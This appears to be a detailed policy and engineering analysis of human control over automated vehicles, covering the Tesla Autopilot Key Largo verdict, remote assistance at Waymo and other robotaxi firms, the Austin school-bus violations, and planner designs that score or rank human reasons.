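In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee held the pedal down. It kept steering, and Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. A car that steers but won't brake is likely to cause mode confusion. The parties disputed whether the pedal had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

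McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at stop signs. But he misunderstood what Autopilot could do, testifying that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

In three months of ownership, the driver had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the final trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

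Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and people without Autopilot run that stop sign too. But Tesla let drivers switch on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, anywhere, including Card Sound Road, even though the owner's manual said it was only for highways and limited-access roads. The victim was a bystander who had not agreed to supervise Autopilot, and according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first trial over an Autopilot crash that killed a third party.

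In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, responsible for the rest. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla maintains that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would cut its total from $243 million to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the whole $129 million, which would leave the punitive damages unchanged.

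The two sides also fought over the car's data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker known as greentheonly. Within minutes, he found the data in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. A Tesla engineer's testimony indicated that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyer called the company clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything. Bloom did not find sufficient evidence of intent, but she made Tesla pay the cost of retrieving the data.

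Both sides then used the snapshot, which showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a warning at 170 feet would have given McGee less than two seconds. That is little time for a driver reaching for the floor, though the car could have used it to brake. According to the manual, the collision warning had a range of up to 525 feet, or nearly six seconds at that speed. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the data dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict, so the 33 percent may not be purely a judgment on the car's design.

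Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A coalition of business groups filed a brief opposing any legal duty to adopt non-standard safety features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v Tesla Inc*, 2026). In September the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*,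 2026).

### Monitoring the driver and limiting where the feature works

Well before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB had investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash and recommended two safeguards. It said carmakers should stop drivers from using level 2 systems in conditions the systems are not suited to, and should find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. It sent these recommendations to six manufacturers, and Tesla did not respond.

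A steering-wheel sensor is the crudest kind of driver monitoring because it measures force, not attention. It does not detect a driver who is daydreaming with a heavy hand on the wheel, and it can trigger needless warnings for one who is watching carefully. One interviewee found that the car did not register his hand resting on top of the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver's eyes gives a better indication of attention, which is what matters at level 2, although someone can look at a road without taking it in.

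McGee's strikeouts suggest that detecting inattention may be easier than responding to it effectively. The car repeatedly detected that he was inattentive, and he repeatedly got Autopilot back by parking for a moment. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with "high control authority", meaning that it did much of the driving but little to keep the driver involved. Tesla later recalled the cars to add stricter controls. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought these would probably have suspended McGee's access before the crash, but NHTSA noted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether it was adequate.

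Lockouts can be dangerous if the automation switches off as soon as it detects that the driver is inattentive, because she then has to steer when she is least ready to. A safer system would warn her, slow the car and stop it if necessary, and only then lock her out of the feature for long enough to discourage inattention.

Geofencing uses the car's location to block a feature on unsuitable roads. Tesla did not add it in the recall, and argued in court that at level 2 the driver decides when to use the system. That is a fair reading of the SAE levels, but a poor reason to leave the choice to a driver who has failed to supervise 23 times. However, location is only part of an operational design domain. One Tesla driver described sunlight blinding a side camera, which can happen on any road. The plaintiffs' experts also accepted that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator.

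### Sharing the steering

Another approach keeps the driver physically involved. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel continuously, so the driver feels which way the automation is steering and can push against it. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. George and colleagues compared the two in the Delft simulator study, in which 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and used a force-feedback steering wheel.

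The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane road while the drivers overtook slower traffic and avoided oncoming vehicles. They could steer but had no pedals. After one manual trial, each driver completed four trials in each mode, and in each of these the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist. In the traded mode, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control. After the driver had eased off for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back.

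| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Strongest force the driver applied | Lower by 0.57 |
| Smallest time to collision | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, jerkiness, deviation from the car's path | No clear difference |

These results favour shared control, though less strongly than the first row suggests. The researchers timed each reaction from the start of the car's dangerous manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response, but they defined that response differently in the two modes. Under shared control it was the first conflict between the two forces on the wheel, and under traded control it was the moment the driver gained authority. A driver who was only holding the wheel firmly might therefore register as reacting under shared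 control. The longer time to collision does not depend on that definition, but it is the smallest of the four differences.

Drivers also tended to report more control in the shared mode, where they reacted faster. But once the analysis accounted for mode, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in charge. They doubt that complacency explains the result, since drivers in the shared mode tended to react faster and feel more in control. However, that comparison between modes does not rule out complacency within each mode. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer shouldn't present drivers' sense of control as proof that they have control.

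The same caution applies to drivers' ratings of how well the car "understood" them. These ratings fell as steering conflict rose, even though the car was following a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to any driver. A designer could evidently make drivers feel better understood by making the steering wheel resist them less, without making the car adapt to them.

In shared steering, the automation can push too hard, and one driver said that feeling forced into manoeuvres made them feel less responsible. Traded steering can switch control too abruptly, and several drivers described the effort of readjusting afterwards. It can also cause mode confusion if the automation resumes without a clear signal. George and colleagues recommend overrides that take little effort, clear cues about what the car is about to do, and a clear division of authority.

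This evidence alone is a weak basis for choosing a steering system. The study confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings. The drivers came from a university community, faced no real danger and could not brake. Both modes were simple versions without audible warnings. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed eight times in about 14 minutes. A commuter may go months without a failure, so the experiment provides little evidence about how shared steering affects attention over time.

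### Takeover requests

A takeover request can only help with a problem that the software has detected. Takeover requests would not have saved the simulated motorcyclists, because the software did not detect its own failures. A level 2 driver is supposed to catch such errors herself, but a level 3 driver may be reading, so the system needs a reliable way to detect its own mistakes as well as the hazards ahead.

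Requesting a takeover earlier gives the driver more time but produces more false alarms. In the Tesla interviews, drivers complained of braking for no reason and of collision warnings about cars 200 metres away. One driver's display rebooted about every three seconds, with a burst of loud collision beeps each time. Drivers who hear enough false warnings may be slow to believe a real one.

The design also has to cover the driver who does not respond at all. The workshop participants considered it unrealistic to count on level 3 drivers to intervene and wanted more redundancy for human failure as well as technical failure. In practice, the car has to be able to stop safely on its own in a safe place. The better it does this, the closer it comes to level 4 and the less it needs the driver.

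### Names, advertising and training

NHTSA considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control, and it noted that other manufacturers generally prefer words such as "assist". Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had released a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that he had seen it, and one of the plaintiffs' experts admitted having no data to show that the name confused users. But in Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but among hundreds of thousands of buyers it would amount to many drivers.

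Giving the system an accurate name takes little effort and is worth doing. It would help less with drivers like those in the interviews, who knew they were responsible and relaxed anyway.

Training that consists of reminders has the same weakness. Drivers in the Delft study felt highly responsible in both modes, and George and colleagues observe that telling them they were responsible was enough to make them feel so, even where the system may have limited their ability to act on it. Such reminders raise responsibility without raising ability, but under the framework of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, responsibility should depend on ability.

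Driving tests still concentrate on handling an ordinary car, so the workshop participants proposed a more demanding approach, with repeated assessment throughout a driver's life and longer practice in simulators, as airline pilots have. Simulators can let people experience silent failures safely. But a software update can change how the car behaves, so a driver who learned its weaknesses before the update may watch for the wrong ones.

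## Designing for remote staff when no one is driving

A level 4 car has no driver to warn, but it usually has remote staff who can help when its software can't reliably determine what to do. How much control they have depends on what the designer lets them see and do.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote staff can work in three ways, and a company may combine them.

| Arrangement | When the person gets involved | What the person can decide |
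|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Throughout the trip | Whether a vehicle needs help, should stop or should avoid an area |
| Remote assistance | When the vehicle sends a request | The answer to a question, or a path to suggest, while the software keeps driving |
| Remote driving | When the person takes over | Steering, braking and acceleration |

Remote assistance can help a system satisfy tracking, because a person may recognise a reason the software would miss. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of a driverless truck that meets an unusual road closure, and compares the assistant to a dispatcher advising a human trucker. But an assistant can't correct a mistake the software makes confidently, because the vehicle never sends a request. An assistant also can't help with an emergency that will be over in two seconds.

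Someone monitoring the vehicle might catch a mistake the system makes with high confidence, but the job is as dull as a level 2 driver's and gets harder with every extra vehicle on the screen. Remote driving gives a person the most direct control, but she works from pictures that are slightly out of date. It also might give an attacker a route to the steering and brakes, which Aurora cites as a reason for leaving remote driving out.

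None of these arrangements alone provides the informed and responsible person that tracing requires. An assistant who answers one question and returns to the queue may not know what the car will do with the answer. A remote driver is a better candidate, but only for the few metres she drives. An assessor should ask for the names of the managers and engineers who decide which questions a car may send, what it does after each answer, and whether the service keeps running after a mistake, because they are the most plausible candidates.

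### What seven companies told the Senate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants worked overseas. Markey's staff published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines figures from that report with information from the companies' letters.

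| Company | Remote driving | Where staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | Usually 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
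| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 |

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, according to its letter, and about half of all its assistants are in the Philippines. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A US-based Event Response Team deals with collisions and the police. Waymo has also built a tool that this team could use to move a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 mph and with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo does not consider this remote driving and, as of the letter, had never used the tool outside training.

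Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. In its letter, Tesla says staff can take over at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph, so they can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to fetch it. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control starts only when the car is stationary. An assessor should ask which is right, because taking over a rolling car carries more risk.

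All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests means little because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. May Mobility objected that the numbers could mislead because companies count sessions differently. Nuro cited security and privacy. Motional came closest to answering by disclosing what its staff help with, though not how often. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now.

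Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies withhold the figures because disclosure would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are", Futurism reported. Markey's office argues that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without the figures.

A count of requests could exaggerate Waymo's dependence on people, as the company says, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would largely address the concern. May Mobility's complaint supports adopting a common definition but does little to justify keeping the figures secret. Regulators could at least see them in confidence, and designers need them anyway to know how many people to employ.

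### Delay and workload

Delay affects both the video a remote driver sees and the commands she sends. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels about 7 metres at 50 km/h, or 2.2 metres at 10 mph, during the combined delay, in addition to the distance it covers while she reacts. A low speed limit for remote driving is therefore sensible, but nobody can calculate Tesla's margin without knowing its delay.

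Markey's original letter cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds reduced performance in remote driving, but his staff acknowledge that no study has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo puts the average time between a request and an answer at "a matter of seconds", most of which the assistant presumably spends looking and deciding. Answering from the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, which is small by comparison. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 70 metres in five seconds, so it has to drive or wait safely until the answer arrives and then check that the answer still applies.

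Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. Fewer vehicles would have been on the road at any moment, since they have to charge, but the assistants still could not have watched every one closely. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that assistants do not monitor vehicles continuously.

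The same post reports over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so there are about 34 rides per assistant per hour, or one every 106 seconds. At that ratio, an assistant could handle a one-minute request on every ride or spend most of the shift waiting, so the ratio can't replace the figure Waymo withheld.

Averages also don't show how long cars will wait in an emergency, when many need help at the same time. A power cut in December 2025 stalled Waymos across San Francisco, and on 4 July 2026 dozens of them caused an hours-long jam in the city's Presidio district, according to KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026). If 700 cars sent a request at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait five minutes even if all 70 assistants were free.

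### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule, often by slowing or stopping at first and then driving on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the bus's way and moved the car on. Designers have to rank the human reasons a system responds to as well as include them, because this software put not obstructing a bus ahead of the safety of the children getting off.

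A Waymo safety committee approved a software fix on 30 October, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By 24 November the district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply.

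Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Its chief safety officer said its cars handled school buses better than people do, and noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. That total shows how badly people drive around buses, but a fair comparison needs the rate per encounter. A suspension limited to school hours would also have cost Waymo fairly little while it tested the fix.

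On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### The assistant who answered "No"

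In at least one case after the fix, a person gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, which happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January. An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

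The NTSB's account was preliminary, and the agency had not determined the probable cause. It does show that a person can wrongly tell a vehicle to go after the software has correctly stopped it. The recall addressed a different fault, so better software for yielding to buses would not by itself have prevented this failure.

Markey's office asked why the car followed unsafe advice. This is more useful than its other questions, which were whether this assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Licensing is unlikely to explain the error because the assistant was in Michigan, and outdated images are unlikely to explain it because the bus was still displaying its signals when the car moved off.

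All seven companies gave assurances that their software would not carry out unsafe advice, but this safeguard protects people only if the software has independent grounds for rejecting the advice. In Waymo's example, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it, which the car can check with its own sensors. On East Oltorf Street, however, the car had referred a question of fact to a person, and the wrong answer removed its reason for waiting. The lane ahead may well have been clear, so a sensor check of the path might not have kept the car from proceeding.

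Markey had asked each company to describe any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo declined on 17 February, citing confidentiality. Two weeks later, the NTSB published the remote assistant's answer.

The role of remote staff has varied across Waymo investigations. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NTSB recorded a remote assistant's involvement only after the collision, when the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

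### Proposed federal rules

German and British law provides for people who oversee driverless vehicles remotely, but the United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was working on a bill to cover remote assistants' location, qualifications and delay, and to require reporting. His office (2026) said in January that his earlier AV Safety Data Act would make companies report miles driven, injuries and unplanned stoppages. Data on stoppages would show some cases where help failed or came too late, but not how often it succeeded.

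The BUILD America 250 Act, a broad surface-transportation bill with a framework for driverless trucks, would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A location rule may help with security and legal oversight, but it would have made no difference on East Oltorf Street.

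### Requirements for the designer

How readily the car acts on a remote assistant's answer should depend on the consequences of a wrong answer. If an assistant wrongly confirms that a bus is loading children, the car waits a little longer, but if the assistant wrongly denies it, the car may drive into their path. The car can therefore act at once on advice to be more cautious, but it should drop a precaution only when a second assistant or its own sensors support that advice. The assistant also needs a "cannot tell" button, which keeps the car where it is. These measures will sometimes hold up traffic, so designers should require the additional support only in serious cases.

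To answer well, a remote assistant needs a current view of the whole scene, a clear warning if the images are old, and information about what the car will do after each answer. Zoox shows its staff what the car detects and hears and what it intends to do. Remote staff have to understand explanations within seconds, which limits how much detail is useful.

Training should match the task. Waymo certifies assistants separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months, and Motional's training programme takes about 60 days. A driver's licence is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show that someone can spot a school bus's stop arm on a small video image. A company could test that skill by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the request queue and measuring how often each assistant gets them wrong.

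Remote assistants' working conditions vary more than they should. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo assesses its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage hasty answers to hard questions. It also decertifies them immediately after a mistake until they retrain. This protects the public in the short term, but it may discourage assistants from reporting their own errors and can place the blame on someone who had seconds to answer a badly designed question. Aurora investigates how an error arose and whether its tools or procedures should change, which is more likely to trace the error back to the people who designed the question.

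Staffing has to allow for surges, and the fleet has to shrink when staff cannot keep up. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and will call in more staff, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

Finally, the car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, because the connection may fail when it is needed. Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks to leave the motorway if nobody answers. If the car can complete the manoeuvre alone and stops somewhere harmless, such a stop is better evidence of sound design than of dependence on timely advice, which is how Markey's office treats it. Not every stop is harmless, and Waymo's 2 mph tool exists because a car may end up partly in a fast lane.

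A stopped car can also block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispin, told KALW that driverless cars commonly disrupt emergency work and that crews have to deal with them directly. Congressman Kevin Mullin's bill, announced in July 2026, would set national procedures for these encounters, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*. It would create a 24-hour hotline to the companies and a way for local officials to ask companies to keep cars out of an area. Designers can provide these without waiting for the bill, and should test them with a whole fleet involved and the phone network down, since both may happen at once in a citywide emergency.

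## Making the driving software respond to human reasons

Remote staff can't help with a decision that has to be made in two seconds, and a driverless car makes such decisions constantly. For these decisions to respond to human reasons, designers have to build the reasons into the software beforehand, mostly into the planner, the part that compares possible paths and picks one. The designer identifies the people a manoeuvre affects, states their reasons and turns each reason into a quantity. The planner then scores every candidate path against those quantities.

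Ordinary planners score paths too, for length, smoothness and distance from obstacles. Tracking also links each score to a person whose reason it represents, so that someone can ask whether the software has left anyone out.

### Eliciting the reasons

Suryana's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), proceeds from interviews to simulation. Suryana asked 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and why. Their answers yielded 13 kinds of reason, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness and environmental impact. No new kind appeared after the 14th interview.

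Sorting the reasons into levels, from moral values down to moment-by-moment control, was harder, so a designer can rely on the list of reasons more than on the levels assigned to them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two coders reached 0.77 on which reasons were moral, but only between 0 and 0.22 on strategic and operational reasons. They settled the differences by discussion.

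The specialists also watched a video of a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The car's passenger had a meeting to get to, and the oncoming lane was empty. When asked whose intentions mattered most, 12 of the 17 who answered chose the cyclist, five chose the policymaker responsible for the lines, and none chose the passenger. The eighteenth specialist refused to rank them, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter. Several thought the car should cross the lines and overtake. Only one, an expert on the law of automated vehicles, said outright that it should stay behind.

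Suryana derives an order of priority from these interviews. The car should protect the most vulnerable road users first and obey the law by default. It may break a traffic rule only if doing so fully maintains safety and serves the public good, not just its occupants' convenience.

### From reasons to a new plan

For the simulations, Suryana reduced this to three people, each with a score. A score stays at 1 until the car crosses some threshold, then decays exponentially towards 0.

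- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver's score falls after 10 seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist.
- The policymaker's score falls as the car moves into the oncoming lane.

For example, once the driver has been stuck behind the cyclist for more than 10 seconds, the driver's score is e^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the total time stuck in seconds. Suryana took the distance and time thresholds from studies of cyclists and drivers, but chose the shape of the decay for clarity rather than fitting it to data.

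A supervisory layer recalculates the scores as the car drives and triggers a new plan if any of them drops below 0.7. In the simulation, this happened after 11.5 seconds. Until then, the planner had treated the oncoming lane much like an obstacle. The layer lowered the penalty for entering it, and the planner then generated a path around the cyclist. The car reached its goal in 18 seconds, compared with 35 seconds without the layer, when it stayed behind the cyclist.

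So a designer can make a plan respond to a reason without rebuilding the software that steers and brakes. But the driver's score for lost time triggered the manoeuvre, not the cyclist's score, though she may well have welcomed it. The specialists had ranked the passenger's hurry last, and Suryana's own principle rules out breaking a traffic rule for the occupants' convenience alone.

### Scoring the paths

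The supervisory layer decides when to look for another path, but does not say which is best. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, add a formula for that:

score of a path = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

Each S is one person's average score along the path, and each w is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. B is a "balance function" that equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is 0. It is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone.

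B depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every path and never changes which path ranks first. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.404 (the dissertation prints 0.487). A designer who wants to protect a neglected person needs to set a minimum for that person's score as well as for her weight.

In the test, a cyclist rode at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and an empty oncoming lane. The car could pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the largest gap, while giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Near the weightings where the preferred option changed, a slight adjustment switched the choice abruptly.

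Awkwardly, the method recommended the closest pass even though it began with specialists who put cyclists first. This is partly because Suryana had not built their ranking into the weights, and probably also because of the shape of the scores. With the 8-metre threshold, a car 1 metre from the cyclist scores 0.25 for distance and a car 2 metres away scores 0.30, so the extra metre adds only 0.05, while straying one metre over the line cuts the policymaker's score from 1 to 0.82.

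Averaging also hides brief dangers. A 20-second manoeuvre that scores 1 except for one second at 0.25 still averages 0.96. The lowest score on the path would be a better measure of safety.

### From perception to control

Suryana argues that tracking has to operate in every part of the software, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. For example, the scoring formula sets the cyclist's score to 1 whenever the car measures no cyclist within 8 metres, so if the sensors miss her, a path straight through her scores as well as an empty road. If the software expects her to turn off and she rides on, it scores paths for a situation that won't occur. If the controller lets the car drift half a metre from the chosen path, an acceptable gap can become a frightening one.

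Better priorities in the planner would not have helped in Tempe, where the software failed to predict that Herzberg was crossing.

### Ranked rules, safe distances and shared risk

Weighted scores are only one way to put reasons into a planner. A rulebook ranks them instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule r gives a path x a violation score r(x), with 0 for full compliance. Path x is at least as good as path y if:

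for every rule r where r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ where r′(x) < r′(y)

x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. No amount of saved time can then compensate for a collision, whereas in a weighted sum it might. Designers can leave two rules unranked where society has not decided between them. The drawback is that a trivial breach of a higher rule outweighs a serious breach of a lower one, unless the designer writes some tolerance into the higher rule.

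Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), turns careful driving into minimum distances. The distance behind a vehicle in front is:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the vehicle in front and t the response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. If a car is following a cyclist and both are doing 15 km/h, with a response time of half a second and a, b and B set to 2, 4 and 5 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 3.9 metres.

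That is less than half the 8 metres at which Suryana's cyclist starts to feel uneasy, so a car can be formally safe and still make a cyclist ahead of it uneasy. The model has similar rules for sideways gaps, right of way and limited visibility. If its assumptions hold, it can be used to show that a car will not cause a crash. Because it has no term for delay or comfort, it can be used to rule out unsafe paths but not to choose among the rest.

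Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, work with risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. At the core of their planner is a cost to minimise:

cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × burden on whoever is worst off

This approach adds a term for responsibility and a limit on acceptable risk. It can represent a trade-off the other approaches handle poorly, in which a wider pass protects the cyclist but exposes the people in the car to oncoming traffic. The inequality term requires caution because a planner could reduce it by endangering the safer person, and only the other terms discourage that. Risk also does not capture legality, because crossing a solid line into an empty lane may endanger nobody.

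Suryana and colleagues cite the criticism that it is unclear how the designers of these planners chose the ethical principles or resolved conflicts between them. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a formula that gives each party a third of the weight.

### One cyclist, three paths

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A car that could travel at 30 km/h is behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, with 500 metres of solid line ahead and no oncoming traffic. Waiting behind her until the line ends adds a minute to the trip. Passing within the lane leaves her about 0.8 metres of clearance, while crossing the line leaves her 2 metres. The scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the legality score reflects only whether the car crosses the solid line. A law on minimum passing distances would also lower the legality score of the close pass.

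| Path | Cyclist safety | Legality | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass closely in lane | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross the line with a wide gap | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Three sets of weights produce three different choices.

| Weights for safety, legality, delay | Wait | Close pass | Cross the line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | Close pass |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Cross the line |
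| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Wait |

With equal weights, the software again chooses the most dangerous path, because perfect scores for legality and delay make up for a poor safety score. With half the weight on safety, the choice between crossing and waiting flips when the weight on legality reaches 0.225, so it can depend on whether that weight is 0.22 or 0.23, a distinction that seems hard to defend in court.

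A strict ranking would put safety first, then legality, then delay. The car would wait, because waiting scores 0.9 on safety and crossing the line scores 0.8, so the lower-ranked reasons aren't compared. The decision can still flip just as suddenly, even though this method looks more principled. If a minute with a car behind her unnerved the cyclist enough to cut the safety score for waiting to 0.75, the same ranking would send the car across the line, regardless of legality.

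A pass mark for safety helps with both methods. Counting any path that scores at least 0.7 as safe enough rules out the close pass. Under the strict ranking, waiting and crossing then tie on safety, so legality decides and the car waits. With equal weights, the car also waits, by 0.63 to 0.60. The pass mark is a judgement, and a path just below it still loses to one just above. But people can debate how much room a cyclist needs far more easily than the exact value of a weight.

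### Planners that learn from data

A planner trained on human driving has no such table to inspect. The reasons for its behaviour are implicit in the drivers' examples, along with their bad habits. Suryana similarly argues that models that learn courtesy from data reproduce considerate behaviour without representing why people find it considerate.

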